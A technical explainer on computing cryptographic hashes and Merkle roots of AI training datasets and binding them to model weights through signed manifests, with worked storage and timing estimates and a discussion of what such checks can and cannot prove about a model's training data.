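# Hashing a training dataset and binding the hash to a model, so that the model can be checked against its claimed data

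## What a dataset hash can and cannot say about a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, and changing a single byte of the file changes the value. Software publishers have long posted these values beside their downloads so that users can check that a file arrived intact. An AI developer can similarly compute a hash of the training dataset (the dataset hash), publish it and attach it to the model. Here, "model" means both the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour, and the code that defines, trains or runs it. Someone who later comes across the model, such as a regulator or a novelist who suspects that her books were used to train it, may want to know whether the model in use came from that data.

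At present such a person mostly has to take the developer's word. Models on public repositories such as Hugging Face come with a model card, a page on which the developer describes the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing stops a publisher from lying on it. The weights don't help much either. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) observes that the finished state of a network does not in general allow reliable conclusions about what happened during training. A dataset hash at least gives this person something to check, though how much it settles depends on which part of the developer's claim is in doubt.

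The example from here on is an invented model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, which fill 14 GB at two bytes each. The claimed data, the dataset the developer says it used, contains 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models split text into. That is about 8 TB of text in 2 billion documents, averaging 1,000 tokens and 4 KB each. Training went through the data once, in 500,000 steps that each read 4 million tokens and adjusted the weights slightly. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces all 8 TB to a 32-byte hash.

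### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Those 32 bytes are useful because of three properties. *Hash Functions*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists these properties for every hash function the agency approves. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash, even if they can choose both.

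Second-preimage resistance stops an outsider from replacing an honest developer's dataset with a doctored one that has the same hash. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, finding such a dataset takes about 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance stops a dishonest developer from preparing two datasets with the same hash and later producing whichever suits the occasion. This takes only about 2^128 attempts, because the developer can vary both datasets until their hashes match. Both attacks are infeasible, so for practical purposes a SHA-256 hash fixes one dataset, even if its publisher is dishonest.

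Preimage resistance doesn't hide an input that someone can guess, because they can hash the guess and compare. Nobody will guess 8 TB of text, but anyone with a public web page can test whether a hash matches a document copied from it. A commitment addresses this problem. It is a published value that fixes what its author can later reveal, without revealing it now. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give two requirements. A commitment must be hiding (it discloses nothing about the content) and binding (its author cannot later open it to different content). A plain hash of a guessable record is binding but not hiding. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore hash each record x with a fresh random value r, as H(x, r). Without r, nobody can test a guess, and the developer opens the commitment by disclosing both x and r.

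A hash also doesn't show who published it, so the developer adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make and anyone with the matching public key can verify. Under the usual security standard, an attacker who has collected many signed messages must still be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one. The verifier, the party that checks the claim, also has to know that the public key belongs to the developer, so Berghoff requires both a signature and proper authentication of it, for instance through certificates. A valid signature then shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

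### Merkle trees

A verifier can't check one document against a single hash over 8 TB without having all the other documents. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, removes that requirement. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the specification for public logs of website certificates, describes it as a binary tree in which each node above the leaves is a hash of its children.

With four records x1 to x4, and a vertical bar for joining two values end to end, the tree has three levels:

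- At the bottom are the four leaves: h1 = H(x1), h2 = H(x2), h3 = H(x3) and h4 = H(x4).
- Above them are two nodes: h12 = H(h1 | h2) and h34 = H(h3 | h4).
- At the top is the Merkle root: H(h12 | h34).

The developer publishes only the root. A change to x3 changes h3, which changes h34, which changes the root, so the root depends on all four records and their order. To show that x3 is among them, the developer gives the verifier x3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4 and h12. The verifier hashes x3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 and hashes them to get h34, then joins h12 with h34, hashes them, and compares the result with the published root. The verifier learns nothing directly about x1, x2 or x4.

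As Berghoff notes, the work grows with the logarithm of the number of records. The 2 billion documents in the example fit into a tree with 31 levels above the leaves, since 2^31 is about 2.15 billion. An inclusion proof for any one of them is therefore 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, compared with the 8 TB that a plain hash would require. Berghoff's claim that hashes from intermediate levels leak nothing about the underlying data is slightly too strong when records are guessable. In the proof above, h4 lets the verifier test guesses about x4, and h12 does the same for x1 and x2 together. Adding random values to the leaves prevents these tests.

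### Four links between the data and the running model

The stranger's question covers four separate claims, and it is easy to run them together:

- Data to hash: the published value really is the hash of the claimed data.
- Hash to code: the hash that accompanies the model's code and weight files is the one the developer issued for them.
- Data to weights: training on the claimed data produced these weights.
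- Weights to service: the model that answers users runs on the weights to which the developer attached the hash.

Hash functions and signatures deal well with data to hash and hash to code. They do not touch data to weights, as a case of two lines shows. Write D for the claimed data, D* for the data the developer actually used, and W for the weights:

- Published: H(D), with the developer's valid signature, in the same folder as W.
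- What happened: W came from training on D*, which is D plus 50 million pirated documents.

A verifier who downloads the 8 TB dataset and hashes it gets H(D). The signature verifies, and the files are the ones the developer put in the folder. These checks all succeed even though the claim about training is false, because H(D) is computed without the weights W. The developer could have hashed any other data, such as an encyclopedia, and placed the result beside any weights.

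Hashing the data and weights together, as H(D | W), shows only that somebody held both files at the same time, not that the weights were trained on the data. Publishing H(D) before training begins shows that the developer had the data in time to use it, but doesn't show that the developer used it and nothing else. Even an honest developer can publish the wrong hash by hashing the folder before a last round of filtering.

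The gap matters most when the stranger wants proof that a record was not used in training. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a tree that lets a trainer prove that a given record is *not* in the committed set, with copyright disputes as one intended use. The proof covers only that set, so in the two-line case the developer could correctly prove that a pirated novel is absent from D even though it was used to train W. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that proofs against a commitment become meaningful only once there is assurance that the trainer computed the commitment correctly.

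### Two opponents

Whether the gap is serious depends on whom the check is meant to stop. Much of the security literature is about attackers who alter files against the developer's wishes. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe attackers who upload models to public repositories under names that imitate well-known organisations. They also cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let anyone who found them upload malicious models under other people's names. The attacker may also work for the developer. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

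A developer who lies about the training data is a different opponent, because the developer holds the signing key, chooses what to hash and writes the accompanying documents. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a trainer who used data that breaks the verifier's rules, such as terms of service or a regulation, and therefore claims to have used a different dataset. They assume that such a developer is cautious and will lie only when detection is unlikely.

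| Link | Someone who alters files | A developer who lies |
|---|---|---|
| Data to hash | Can change records after publication; anyone who recomputes the hash will notice | Cannot fit a second dataset to the same hash, but decides which dataset to hash |
| Hash to code | Can swap the hash or the files; a signature exposes this unless the attacker has the signing key | Can sign a false statement, and the signature verifies |
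| Data to weights | Needs access to the training run itself | Can train on other data while the hash and signature checks succeed |
| Weights to service | Can replace the weights on the machine that runs the model | Can serve a different model from the one on record |

A signed hash strongly protects the links from data to hash and from hash to code against outside attackers. Its only protection against a lying developer, though a useful one, is that the developer cannot quietly change its claim about the data later. If a leaked document or a court order reveals what went into the training run, that data can be checked against the original hash.

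The link from weights to service fails most easily when users access the model over the internet and never hold its files. Balan and colleagues note that these customers cannot tell which model is answering them, and that the company may save money by running a cheaper model than the one they paid for. If the party running the model (the operator) is a separate company from the developer, it has the same opportunity.

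Checking all four links does not detect data poisoning that happens before the data is hashed. An outsider can tamper with public web pages before the developer collects them, or an insider can edit the data before anyone hashes it. Every check then succeeds, because the hash matches the poisoned data and the model was trained on that data. Berghoff states that verifying the training procedure does not settle whether the data is harmless, and he considered the methods available at the time for detecting harmful data unreliable.

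### Where the idea comes from

Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed a procedure in 2020 to address poisoning. The developer builds a hash tree over a full description of the training run and signs the root. The description covers general metadata, the network design, the training method, a numbered list of hashes of the training data, the order in which the data were used, and the initial weights. A verifier then checks, in order, that the signature is authentic, that the description hashes to the root, that the data match the listed hashes, and that repeating the training yields the same final weights.

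Only repeating the training tests whether the data produced the weights, and this step takes nearly all the computation. Berghoff treats the hashing as negligible by comparison and also offers a version that reduces the computation by repeating only a sample of the run. His guarantee assumes that training is deterministic, so that the same training description always produces the same weights. Choi and colleagues reject that assumption for real hardware, where small numerical noise means that no two runs produce exactly the same weights. They also object that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training.

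*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that does not require retraining the model. It adapts an earlier system for authenticating news images and video. Each dataset, piece of software and model gets a manifest, a signed file that lists its hashes, and a model's manifest can point to the manifests of the datasets used to train it. The trainer verifies the datasets before training, and afterwards writes and signs the model's manifest. This protects an honest trainer from altered inputs, and users from altered models. However, the link from model to data is only the trainer's claim, so a manifest that points to the wrong dataset will still pass verification.

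In 2023, Choi and colleagues defined "Proof-of-Training-Data", a problem in which the trainer may lie about the dataset. If the trainer reports the true dataset D*, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If the trainer reports any other dataset D for the same weights, using any computationally feasible strategy, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. A dataset hash alone meets the first requirement but not the second, because the verifier always accepts a false D with a matching hash, whatever the weights are. Choi and colleagues propose heuristic tests and do not claim to have a protocol that provably meets the definition.

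Meiklejohn and colleagues name three ways to tie a commitment to the actual training run. The developer can let a trusted party, such as a regulator, access the data and check the run. The developer can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its inputs. Finally, the developer can train the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The environment would compute the commitment itself. They leave developing all three to later work. Balan and colleagues, who reviewed the cryptographic methods in March 2025, knew of no system that covered the whole chain from the dataset to the answer a user receives.

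## Computing the hash of a training dataset

To link the data to a hash, the developer first has to decide what data to include and in exactly what form. A verifier who decides differently will get a different hash from the same data, so a mismatch would not show that the data differ. Most of the work in this step is writing rules for these choices that a stranger can still follow years later. Any computer can then run SHA-256 over the resulting folder.

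### What counts as the dataset

The documents in the example pass through at least three forms, each with its own hash. The developer collects raw web pages and books, filters out junk and duplicates, and then runs a tokenizer, a program that turns text into a sequence of token numbers. The raw form suits the novelist best because she can compare it with her own copy of a book, but its hash doesn't show what the filter removed or added. The token form is closest to what the training program read, though its hash is of little use to anyone without the tokenizer.

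Developers can cover several forms of the data with one hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering in audio datasets, computes each leaf of its Merkle tree from a sample's identifier, its label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of its extracted numerical features. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes a record's source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing. Changing a label or a licence entry then changes the root, as changing the text does.

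A model's weights depend on how often and in what order the training documents are used, as well as on which documents are in the dataset. For example, a developer may go through an encyclopedia three times and use only a fifth of the available web pages. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by C2PA, an industry coalition that writes standards for recording where media files come from, warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order of the data or with its division into training and test sets. The ordered list of record numbers in Berghoff's hash tree guards against this. At four bytes per number, the list takes up 8 GB for the 2 billion documents in the example.

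If a random-number generator picks the order, its seed can replace the list. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* derives the records for each training step from a seed and the step number. It also keeps counts of attributes such as language, so that a trainer can prove the mixture stayed within stated quotas. *OVIG* (2026) is a scheme in which a committee replays parts of a training run. Its published task includes the batch size and the preprocessing, and both sides can work out the schedule of batches before training starts.

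In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead hash each batch of data when a training step uses it. A program running beside the training code computes the hash and adds it to a signed chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The chain itself therefore records the order of the batches and any repeats. The example run would produce 500,000 entries. The whole system also records the state of the weights and occasionally replays a step. It made training a model with 2 billion parameters take at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machine.

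Models that answer questions then go through further training. Instruction data, which consists of sample requests with good answers, is an ordinary file and can have its own root. C2PA recommends that the record of a fine-tuned model name both the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates answers during training, so nobody can hash them in advance. A person or program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can commit beforehand to the prompts, the scoring program, the starting weights and the random seeds, but has to hash the answers and scores as they appear. If the developer publishes a root for the first stage only, the accompanying statement should make that clear.

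### A canonical form

A text file containing only the word "hello" has a SHA-256 hash that begins with 2cf24dba. Many text editors add an invisible line break at the end of a file, and with that one extra byte the hash begins with 5891b5b5. The same thing happens to whole datasets. Suppose two people hold the same two documents, a.txt and b.txt:

- The first copy is on a Linux machine, where one byte ends each line. The hashing program reads a.txt and then b.txt.
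- The second copy is on a Windows machine, where two bytes end each line. The program reads b.txt first, and the files are still compressed.

Documents that look identical on screen can still contain differences, any one of which changes the hash. Compressing the same input twice can also produce different files, because the common gzip format can store a file name and a modification time.

A canonical form is a written rule for converting all copies of a dataset that should count as equal into the same bytes. It specifies the text encoding, the line endings, the order of files, the order of fields within a record, and whether to hash before or after compression. The signing library by Meiklejohn and colleagues sorts files alphabetically by their full path. C2PA treats a compressed file and its uncompressed version as two assets with separate hashes, and the uncompressed version's record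 can list the compressed file as its source. C2PA's example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that comes as gzip files.

The rule can also be too lenient. If it ignores spaces at the start of a line, two Python programs that differ only in indentation get the same hash, even though they may behave differently. Missing boundaries between fields cause a similar problem, because joining "ab" and "c" gives the same bytes as joining "a" and "bc". *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* writes its leaf as H(x | y | metadata), where x is the input and y is the desired output. If software implements this as plain concatenation, a trainer can move the last sentence of a question to the start of the answer without changing the leaf. Writing the length of each field in front of it prevents this. Liu and Sharma require an encoding that never gives two different inputs the same bytes.

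Merkle trees need two more precautions of this kind. *OVIG* hashes each record together with its position, as H(i | xᵢ), so that nobody can present record 7 as record 12. The IETF specification for certificate logs adds one byte in front of each leaf and a different byte in front of each inner node before hashing. Without these bytes, a dishonest developer could join the two hashes h1 and h2 from the earlier four-record tree and pass the resulting 64 bytes off as a record.

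### One hash or a tree

A flat SHA-256 hash processes the data in order, so it can use only one core, but it is still fast. MinIO, a storage company, reports 1,979 MB per second in its own benchmark of its hashing library, *sha256-simd*, using blocks larger than 1 MB and one core of an AMD Ryzen 7 2700X, a desktop processor with special instructions for SHA-256. At that speed, the 8 TB in the example would take about 67 minutes. The small ARM core in the same benchmark would need about three and a half hours.

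Disks may be slower than the processor. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 800 seconds to hash a 1 TB file on a machine with 128 virtual cores, and found that disk speed was the main bottleneck for large files. At that rate, 8 TB would take 107 minutes. They split the file into 1 GB chunks, hashed the chunks separately and then hashed the list of results. This lets many cores work at once, but the final value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a developer who uses this method has to publish the chunk size too.

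A Merkle tree over 2 billion documents needs almost 2 billion more hashes for the inner nodes, but the input to each is only two 32-byte values. At the speed above, these hashes add about two minutes, though software usually handles small inputs less efficiently than the benchmark suggests. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured 96 seconds for a commitment to 100 million entries, using a more elaborate tree that also supports proofs of absence. If the time grew in proportion, 2 billion entries would take 32 minutes. The researchers could not go beyond 100 million entries with the tree in memory, but expected a version on disk to reach billions.

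The developer also chooses how much data goes into each leaf. For the example dataset, the options compare as follows:

| One leaf holds | Leaves | Levels above the leaves | Inclusion proof | Data needed to check one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset (a flat hash) | 1 | 0 | None | 8 TB |
| A 1 GB file | 8,000 | 13 | 416 bytes | 1 GB |
| A training batch of 4 million tokens | 500,000 | 19 | 608 bytes | 16 MB |
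| A document | 2 billion | 31 | 992 bytes | 4 KB |

Large leaves expose other people's data. With 1 GB leaves, the novelist can check her own document only if the developer gives her about 250,000 documents. Small leaves need more storage. The hashes of 2 billion leaves take up 64 GB, and the inner nodes take up about as much again. Berghoff points out that giving each node four children instead of two removes up to two thirds of the inner nodes and saves about a third of the total storage, which here would reduce 128 GB to about 85 GB. But the inclusion proof grows from 31 hashes to 48, because it needs three neighbouring hashes at each of the 16 levels. Berghoff recommends two children per node where a verifier will pick a few items at random, and wider trees for data that a verifier always checks together.

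### Salting records that someone could guess

The guessing attack described earlier takes little compute when records are short. A core that hashes 2 GB per second can hash roughly 30 million short inputs per second if nothing else slows it down, so it could try all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in under six minutes.

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, faced this problem with exam questions for language models on subjects such as bioterrorism. He proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers, so that only someone who already has the right answer can confirm it. Yes-or-no questions would be useless in this form, because two attempts reveal the answer. He borrows two defences from password storage. The first is a salt, an extra value hashed with the answer, for which he uses the question itself. This makes ready-made tables of common hashes useless, but since the salt is public, an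 attacker can still guess at one question after another. The second is a deliberately slow hash function, set so that a consumer processor core computes about one hash per minute. That is tolerable for an exam, but a developer who hashed 2 billion documents this way would need about 3,800 years on one core.

A secret salt works better for training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues, for example, hash a random value with each record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes paying for training data according to its usefulness, also relies on a random value for secrecy. Storing 2 billion 32-byte values takes 64 GB. The developer can avoid storing them by using a keyed hash function to compute each value from one secret key and the record's number. Revealing one value then doesn't expose the key or the other values, but if the developer loses the key, nobody can open the salted records.

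Secret salts also prevent the novelist from hashing the text of her book and looking for the result in a published list of leaves, so she has to rely on the developer to answer her. One compromise is to salt records that contain personal or confidential information and leave public web pages unsalted.

### Signing, dating and logging the root

A signature ties the root to the developer's key but doesn't prove when the developer signed it. The developer could later sign a different root and backdate it, so the date has to come from someone else. A timestamping service can sign the root together with the current time. Alternatively, the developer can enter the root in an append-only log, a public list where readers can detect whether the operator has altered or removed old entries.

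*Poisoned Acoustics* suggests the version-control system git, a certificate log or a blockchain for this purpose. They aren't equally strong, because the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history. Git therefore helps only if other people keep copies. *OVIG* stores the roots of the dataset and the initial model on a blockchain and keeps the large files elsewhere.

Meiklejohn and colleagues use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that doesn't require developers to guard a long-lived key. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and creates a single-use key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for perhaps ten minutes, that links the account to the public key. The developer signs the hash and submits it to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns an inclusion proof. After that, the developer no longer needs the private key.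 When Meiklejohn and colleagues signed large models this way, the steps after hashing took about half a second. A developer could sign a dataset root the same way, because the procedure only requires a hash.

A developer can still log ten roots for ten different datasets and later point to the most convenient one, but all ten remain publicly visible. A verifier should therefore search for competing entries, and accept only entries that are logged under the developer's known identity and name the model and training stage. The root also helps honest developers detect changes to files in storage. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the trainer recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match.

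### Fingerprints that measure similarity

An exact hash gives the same answer, "different", whether one document has changed or all of them. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype tool from a security company, estimates how much two datasets overlap without access to the data itself. It is based on a technique called MinHash, which works in three steps:

- The program hashes every item, which turns the dataset into a set of hash values.
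- It applies 400 different scrambling functions to the whole set and keeps only the smallest result of each. These 400 values are the fingerprint.
- To compare two datasets, it counts how many of the 400 positions agree.

The share of positions that agree estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both datasets divided by the number of items in either. For any one scrambling function, every item in the pooled datasets has the same chance of producing the smallest result. The two fingerprints agree in that position if, and only if, the item that produces it belongs to both datasets, so the chance of agreement equals the Jaccard index J. With k functions the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), which for 400 functions is at most 2.5 percentage points. Trail of Bits gives an error margin of about 5%, which is twice that maximum.

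In tests on MNIST, the tool estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5% (the true value is 50%). It estimated the overlap between the test set and the combined training and test sets at 13% (the true value is 14.28%). Such estimates could reveal that two models share most of a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned. However, the tool counts items as shared only if they are identical. If someone converts the line endings in every document, the estimated overlap drops to zero. The tool also ignores order and repetition, because its first step turns the dataset into a set.

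A fingerprint of this kind doesn't bind the developer to one dataset. In the earlier example, a developer claims D but trains on D plus 50 million pirated documents. The Jaccard index is 2 billion divided by 2.05 billion, or 97.6%, so about 10 of the 400 positions should differ. A pirated document changes a position only if it produces a smaller result than all 2 billion documents in D, which has about a one in 2 billion chance of happening. Across 50 million documents and 400 functions, this happens about ten times. The developer can run the tool, find the ten or so documents responsible, and train on D and the remaining pirated documents, which together have the same fingerprint as D. This doesn't require breaking a hash function, although the prototype uses SHA-1, for which researchers have found collisions.

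The sensible arrangement is to publish a fingerprint beside an exact hash. Liu and Sharma use both for each batch. A cryptographic hash, BLAKE3, binds the trainer to the batch, and a rolling hash makes it possible to find known passages inside it. For a window of L tokens t₁ to t_L, the rolling hash is the remainder when t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L is divided by a large prime p. To move the window along by one token, the developer only has to subtract the first term, multiply by a and add the new token. This makes it practical to hash every overlapping window, and a verifier can match the results against windows from known texts. The example code uses windows of 32 tokens, so it can find a copied paragraph even when a different title page changes the hash of the whole document.

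### Common faults and how they show

Datasets can change without being renamed. If a publisher removes some documents after a complaint but still labels the download "version 1", the recomputed root no longer matches. If one document has changed in place and the verifier has both the old and the new tree, they can find it by comparing two hashes at each of the 31 levels. Deleting a document near the beginning changes much more of the tree, because every later document moves up one place, and if the leaves include positions, all their hashes change as well. Comparing the documents' own hashes without positions, or comparing two Datasig fingerprints, would show that the datasets are still almost the same. Referring to a dataset by its root as well as its name makes clear which version is meant.

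If a dataset is a list of links, the hash of the list will still match after the content behind the links changes. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, since storing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared a 2018 download of one such dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Re-encoding or resizing an image changes its hash, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an attack. But anyone can buy an expired web domain and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets.

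Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a SHA-256 hash for every image and discarding downloads that don't match. Six of the ten datasets they studied now publish such hashes. Discarding mismatches would leave only a third of the original images in Conceptual Captions 3M. A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when an image is resized or compressed, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check. Hashes also help only if software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one that could verify them. A developer who trains on linked images should therefore hash and keep the downloaded files, since a verifier who follows the links later may receive different ones.

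If the developer hashes the documents but not the preprocessing code, the verifier can hash the 8 TB, get the published root, and still fail to recreate the training batches. A newer tokenizer may split some words differently, or a filter may drop different pages, so that the token sequence differs from the developer's, perhaps within the first batch. The verifier cannot tell whether the cause is a software update or text that the developer slipped in during preprocessing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* solves this by putting a hash of the code into every leaf, but changing one line of code then changes all 2 billion leaves. It is simpler to hash the code and tokenizer files once, hash the finished token sequence, and publish both values beside the root of the documents. A verifier who runs that code on those documents should get the same token hash, and can check this without training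 anything.

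## Attaching the hash to the model's code and weights

The developer has a 32-byte dataset root, 14 GB of weights and some code. The developer can attach the root to the model in several ways, from typing it into a program to using it to generate the model's initial weights. These methods differ in what stops working when someone alters the hash or the files, and in who could still attach the wrong hash without being noticed.

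### A line of code or a field in the weight file

The simplest method is to put the hash in the model code as a constant, such as `DATASET_ROOT = "7af3…"`. No other code uses this constant, so if someone replaces it with another dataset's root hash, the model loads and answers exactly as before. Anyone who can edit the file, including the operator of a website that hosts a copy, can therefore lie about the data. The constant is also easily lost, because many people download only the weights and run them with other software.

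The developer can put the root in the header of the weight file, where it at least travels with the weights. Two common formats, safetensors and GGUF, have headers with room for short text entries. Editing the entry changes the hash of the whole file, so anyone who knows the original file's hash can detect the edit. Everyone else will miss it, because the edit doesn't change the weights or the model's behavior. Converting the file to another format may also drop the entry.

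### Why the signature is a separate file

To make such edits visible, the developer has to publish a signed hash of the weight file as well. In practice, this hash can't be stored in the file's own header, because writing it there changes the file and therefore its hash. It would work only with a value v such that the file containing v hashes to v. Each guess at v has a 1 in 2^256 chance of working, and for about 37% of files no such value exists.

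The dataset root doesn't have this problem, because the weight file isn't part of the dataset. For the weights, the developer could hash only the arrays of numbers, without the header, and then write the result into the header. Verification software would then have to skip the right bytes in every format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against embedded signatures because each of a growing number of model formats would have to be adapted. It recommends a detached signature, a separate file that works the same way for every format. C2PA embeds its manifests in images and videos, but for machine-learning datasets it puts them in a separate "sidecar" file, because the text and binary files used for datasets have no place for a manifest.

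A signature over a whole folder has to leave out the file that holds the signature, for the same reason. Signing tools can skip other files too. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models, for example, skip the files that the version-control system git adds to the folder. Anyone can change a skipped file without breaking the signature, so a verifier should make sure the model doesn't load any of them.

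### A signed manifest

A manifest lists the hashes of all the model's files, and one signature covers the whole list. The main format for this is OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation) Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as a single unit. Because each file has its own hash, someone who downloads only part of a model can check that part.

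OMS writes the list as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for signed records about how people made a piece of software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a "subject", which lists the files it is about, and a "predicate", which contains what it claims about them. A simplified manifest for the example model, with shortened hashes and an invented predicate, could look like this:

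```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "weights-1.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "51c0…"}},
    {"name": "weights-2.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "e97a…"}},
    {"name": "tokenizer.json",        "digest": {"sha256": "0b44…"}},
    {"name": "model.py",              "digest": {"sha256": "c6d8…"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "example-training-claim",
  "predicate": {
    "training_stage":  "first stage, one pass",
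    "dataset_root":    "7af3…",
    "documents":       2000000000,
    "canonical_form":  "sha256 of rules.txt: 2d91…",
    "token_sequence":  "sha256: a05e…"
  }
}
```

The developer signs this text and stores it in one file together with the signature and whatever the verifier needs to check it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this can be a public key or a chain of certificates. With Sigstore, the signing service described earlier, it is the short-lived certificate and the entry in the public log. A verifier then works through four steps:

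1. She decides whose statement she will accept, such as the developer's release account. She checks that the certificate names that account and that the signature is valid. If anyone has changed a character of the manifest, including the dataset root, this step fails.
2. She hashes the four files and compares the results with the list. At 2 GB per second, 14 GB takes about seven seconds. This step fails if someone has altered a single weight or substituted an older tokenizer.
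3. She looks for files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list, since an extra program file might run when the model loads.
4. She obtains the 2 billion documents, converts them to the canonical form, computes their Merkle root and compares it with `dataset_root`.

The second step covers small files as strictly as large ones. In an example from Red Hat, deleting a configuration file from a signed Granite model makes verification fail, even though the weights are unchanged.

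If all four steps succeed, the verifier knows that the developer's account issued a statement linking these weights to this dataset, but the statement may still be false. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, which give a model's hash, from provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced the model. Anyone with the model's files can check the subject list, which is an integrity claim, but neither the files nor the documents show whether the dataset root, a provenance claim, is true.

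CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with false claims. Consumers first decide which signers to trust, and they trust a signer less after catching it in one. This suits claims that people can test, such as a benchmark score. It does much less to deter a developer from lying about training data, because a false root can pass every step above for years.

If the developer signs the model only at publication, an insider can replace the weights after training ends, and the developer will then sign the replacement. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication.

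### One signature or several

Someone can also pair a model with the wrong dataset if the developer signs the weights and the dataset root separately. For example, if the developer signs this year's weights in one file and last year's dataset root in another, and neither file mentions the other, anyone can present the two together and both signatures will verify. Red Hat makes the same objection to signing a model's files one by one, since users can then mix signed files that don't belong together. The statement containing the dataset root should therefore also list the hashes of the weights, as the sample manifest does.

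Separate statements are acceptable if each one names the weights. ralphbean, a contributor to the OMS project, argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model signature should not cover other signed statements. People add security scans and audits for years after a release, sometimes by appending them to a shared file. If the model signature included that file's hash, each addition would invalidate the signature. ralphbean (2025) proposes changing the signing software to leave such files out of the signed list by default.

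However, a website can delete the dataset statement, and the model's own signature will still verify. In ralphbean's view, users can prevent this with a policy that requires certain statements from certain signers. A company may have such a policy, but the novelist who downloads the model from an unfamiliar site won't know that anything is missing. A developer who knows the root at release can avoid the problem by putting it and the canonical-form rules in a small text file in the model folder. OMS then signs that file along with the others, so verification fails if someone deletes it.

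Any legitimate change to the weights also invalidates the original manifest. For example, people often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, the example model shrinks from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, and no weight file matches its old hash. Whoever makes the smaller version has to sign a new manifest that identifies the original weights. A verifier can then follow the chain back to the dataset root, but has to rely on the honesty of two signers. C2PA suggests a similar chain for checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Each released checkpoint would reference the previous checkpoint and the training dataset.

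### Which formats have a place for a dataset hash

OMS is the most widely used of these formats. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. These signatures protect the model's files but usually contain no information about its training data. OMS can list a dataset among the signed files but has no dedicated field for one stored elsewhere. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training-data sources. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, also describes datasets and training records as future steps.

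C2PA already has an entry for the training dataset. Its sample manifest for a brain-scan model lists the network's structure, weights and dataset as "ingredients", each with a web address and a hash. (All three have the same hash, evidently a placeholder.) The manifest's signer supplies the dataset hash, as in the in-toto example above.

CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a piece of software. Its machine learning extension, ML-BOM, describes models and datasets. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) produce CycloneDX records with embedded signatures and tie them to hashes of the training data. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, dismisses CycloneDX records as metadata without cryptographic verification, which is true of many of them, though the format allows for it.

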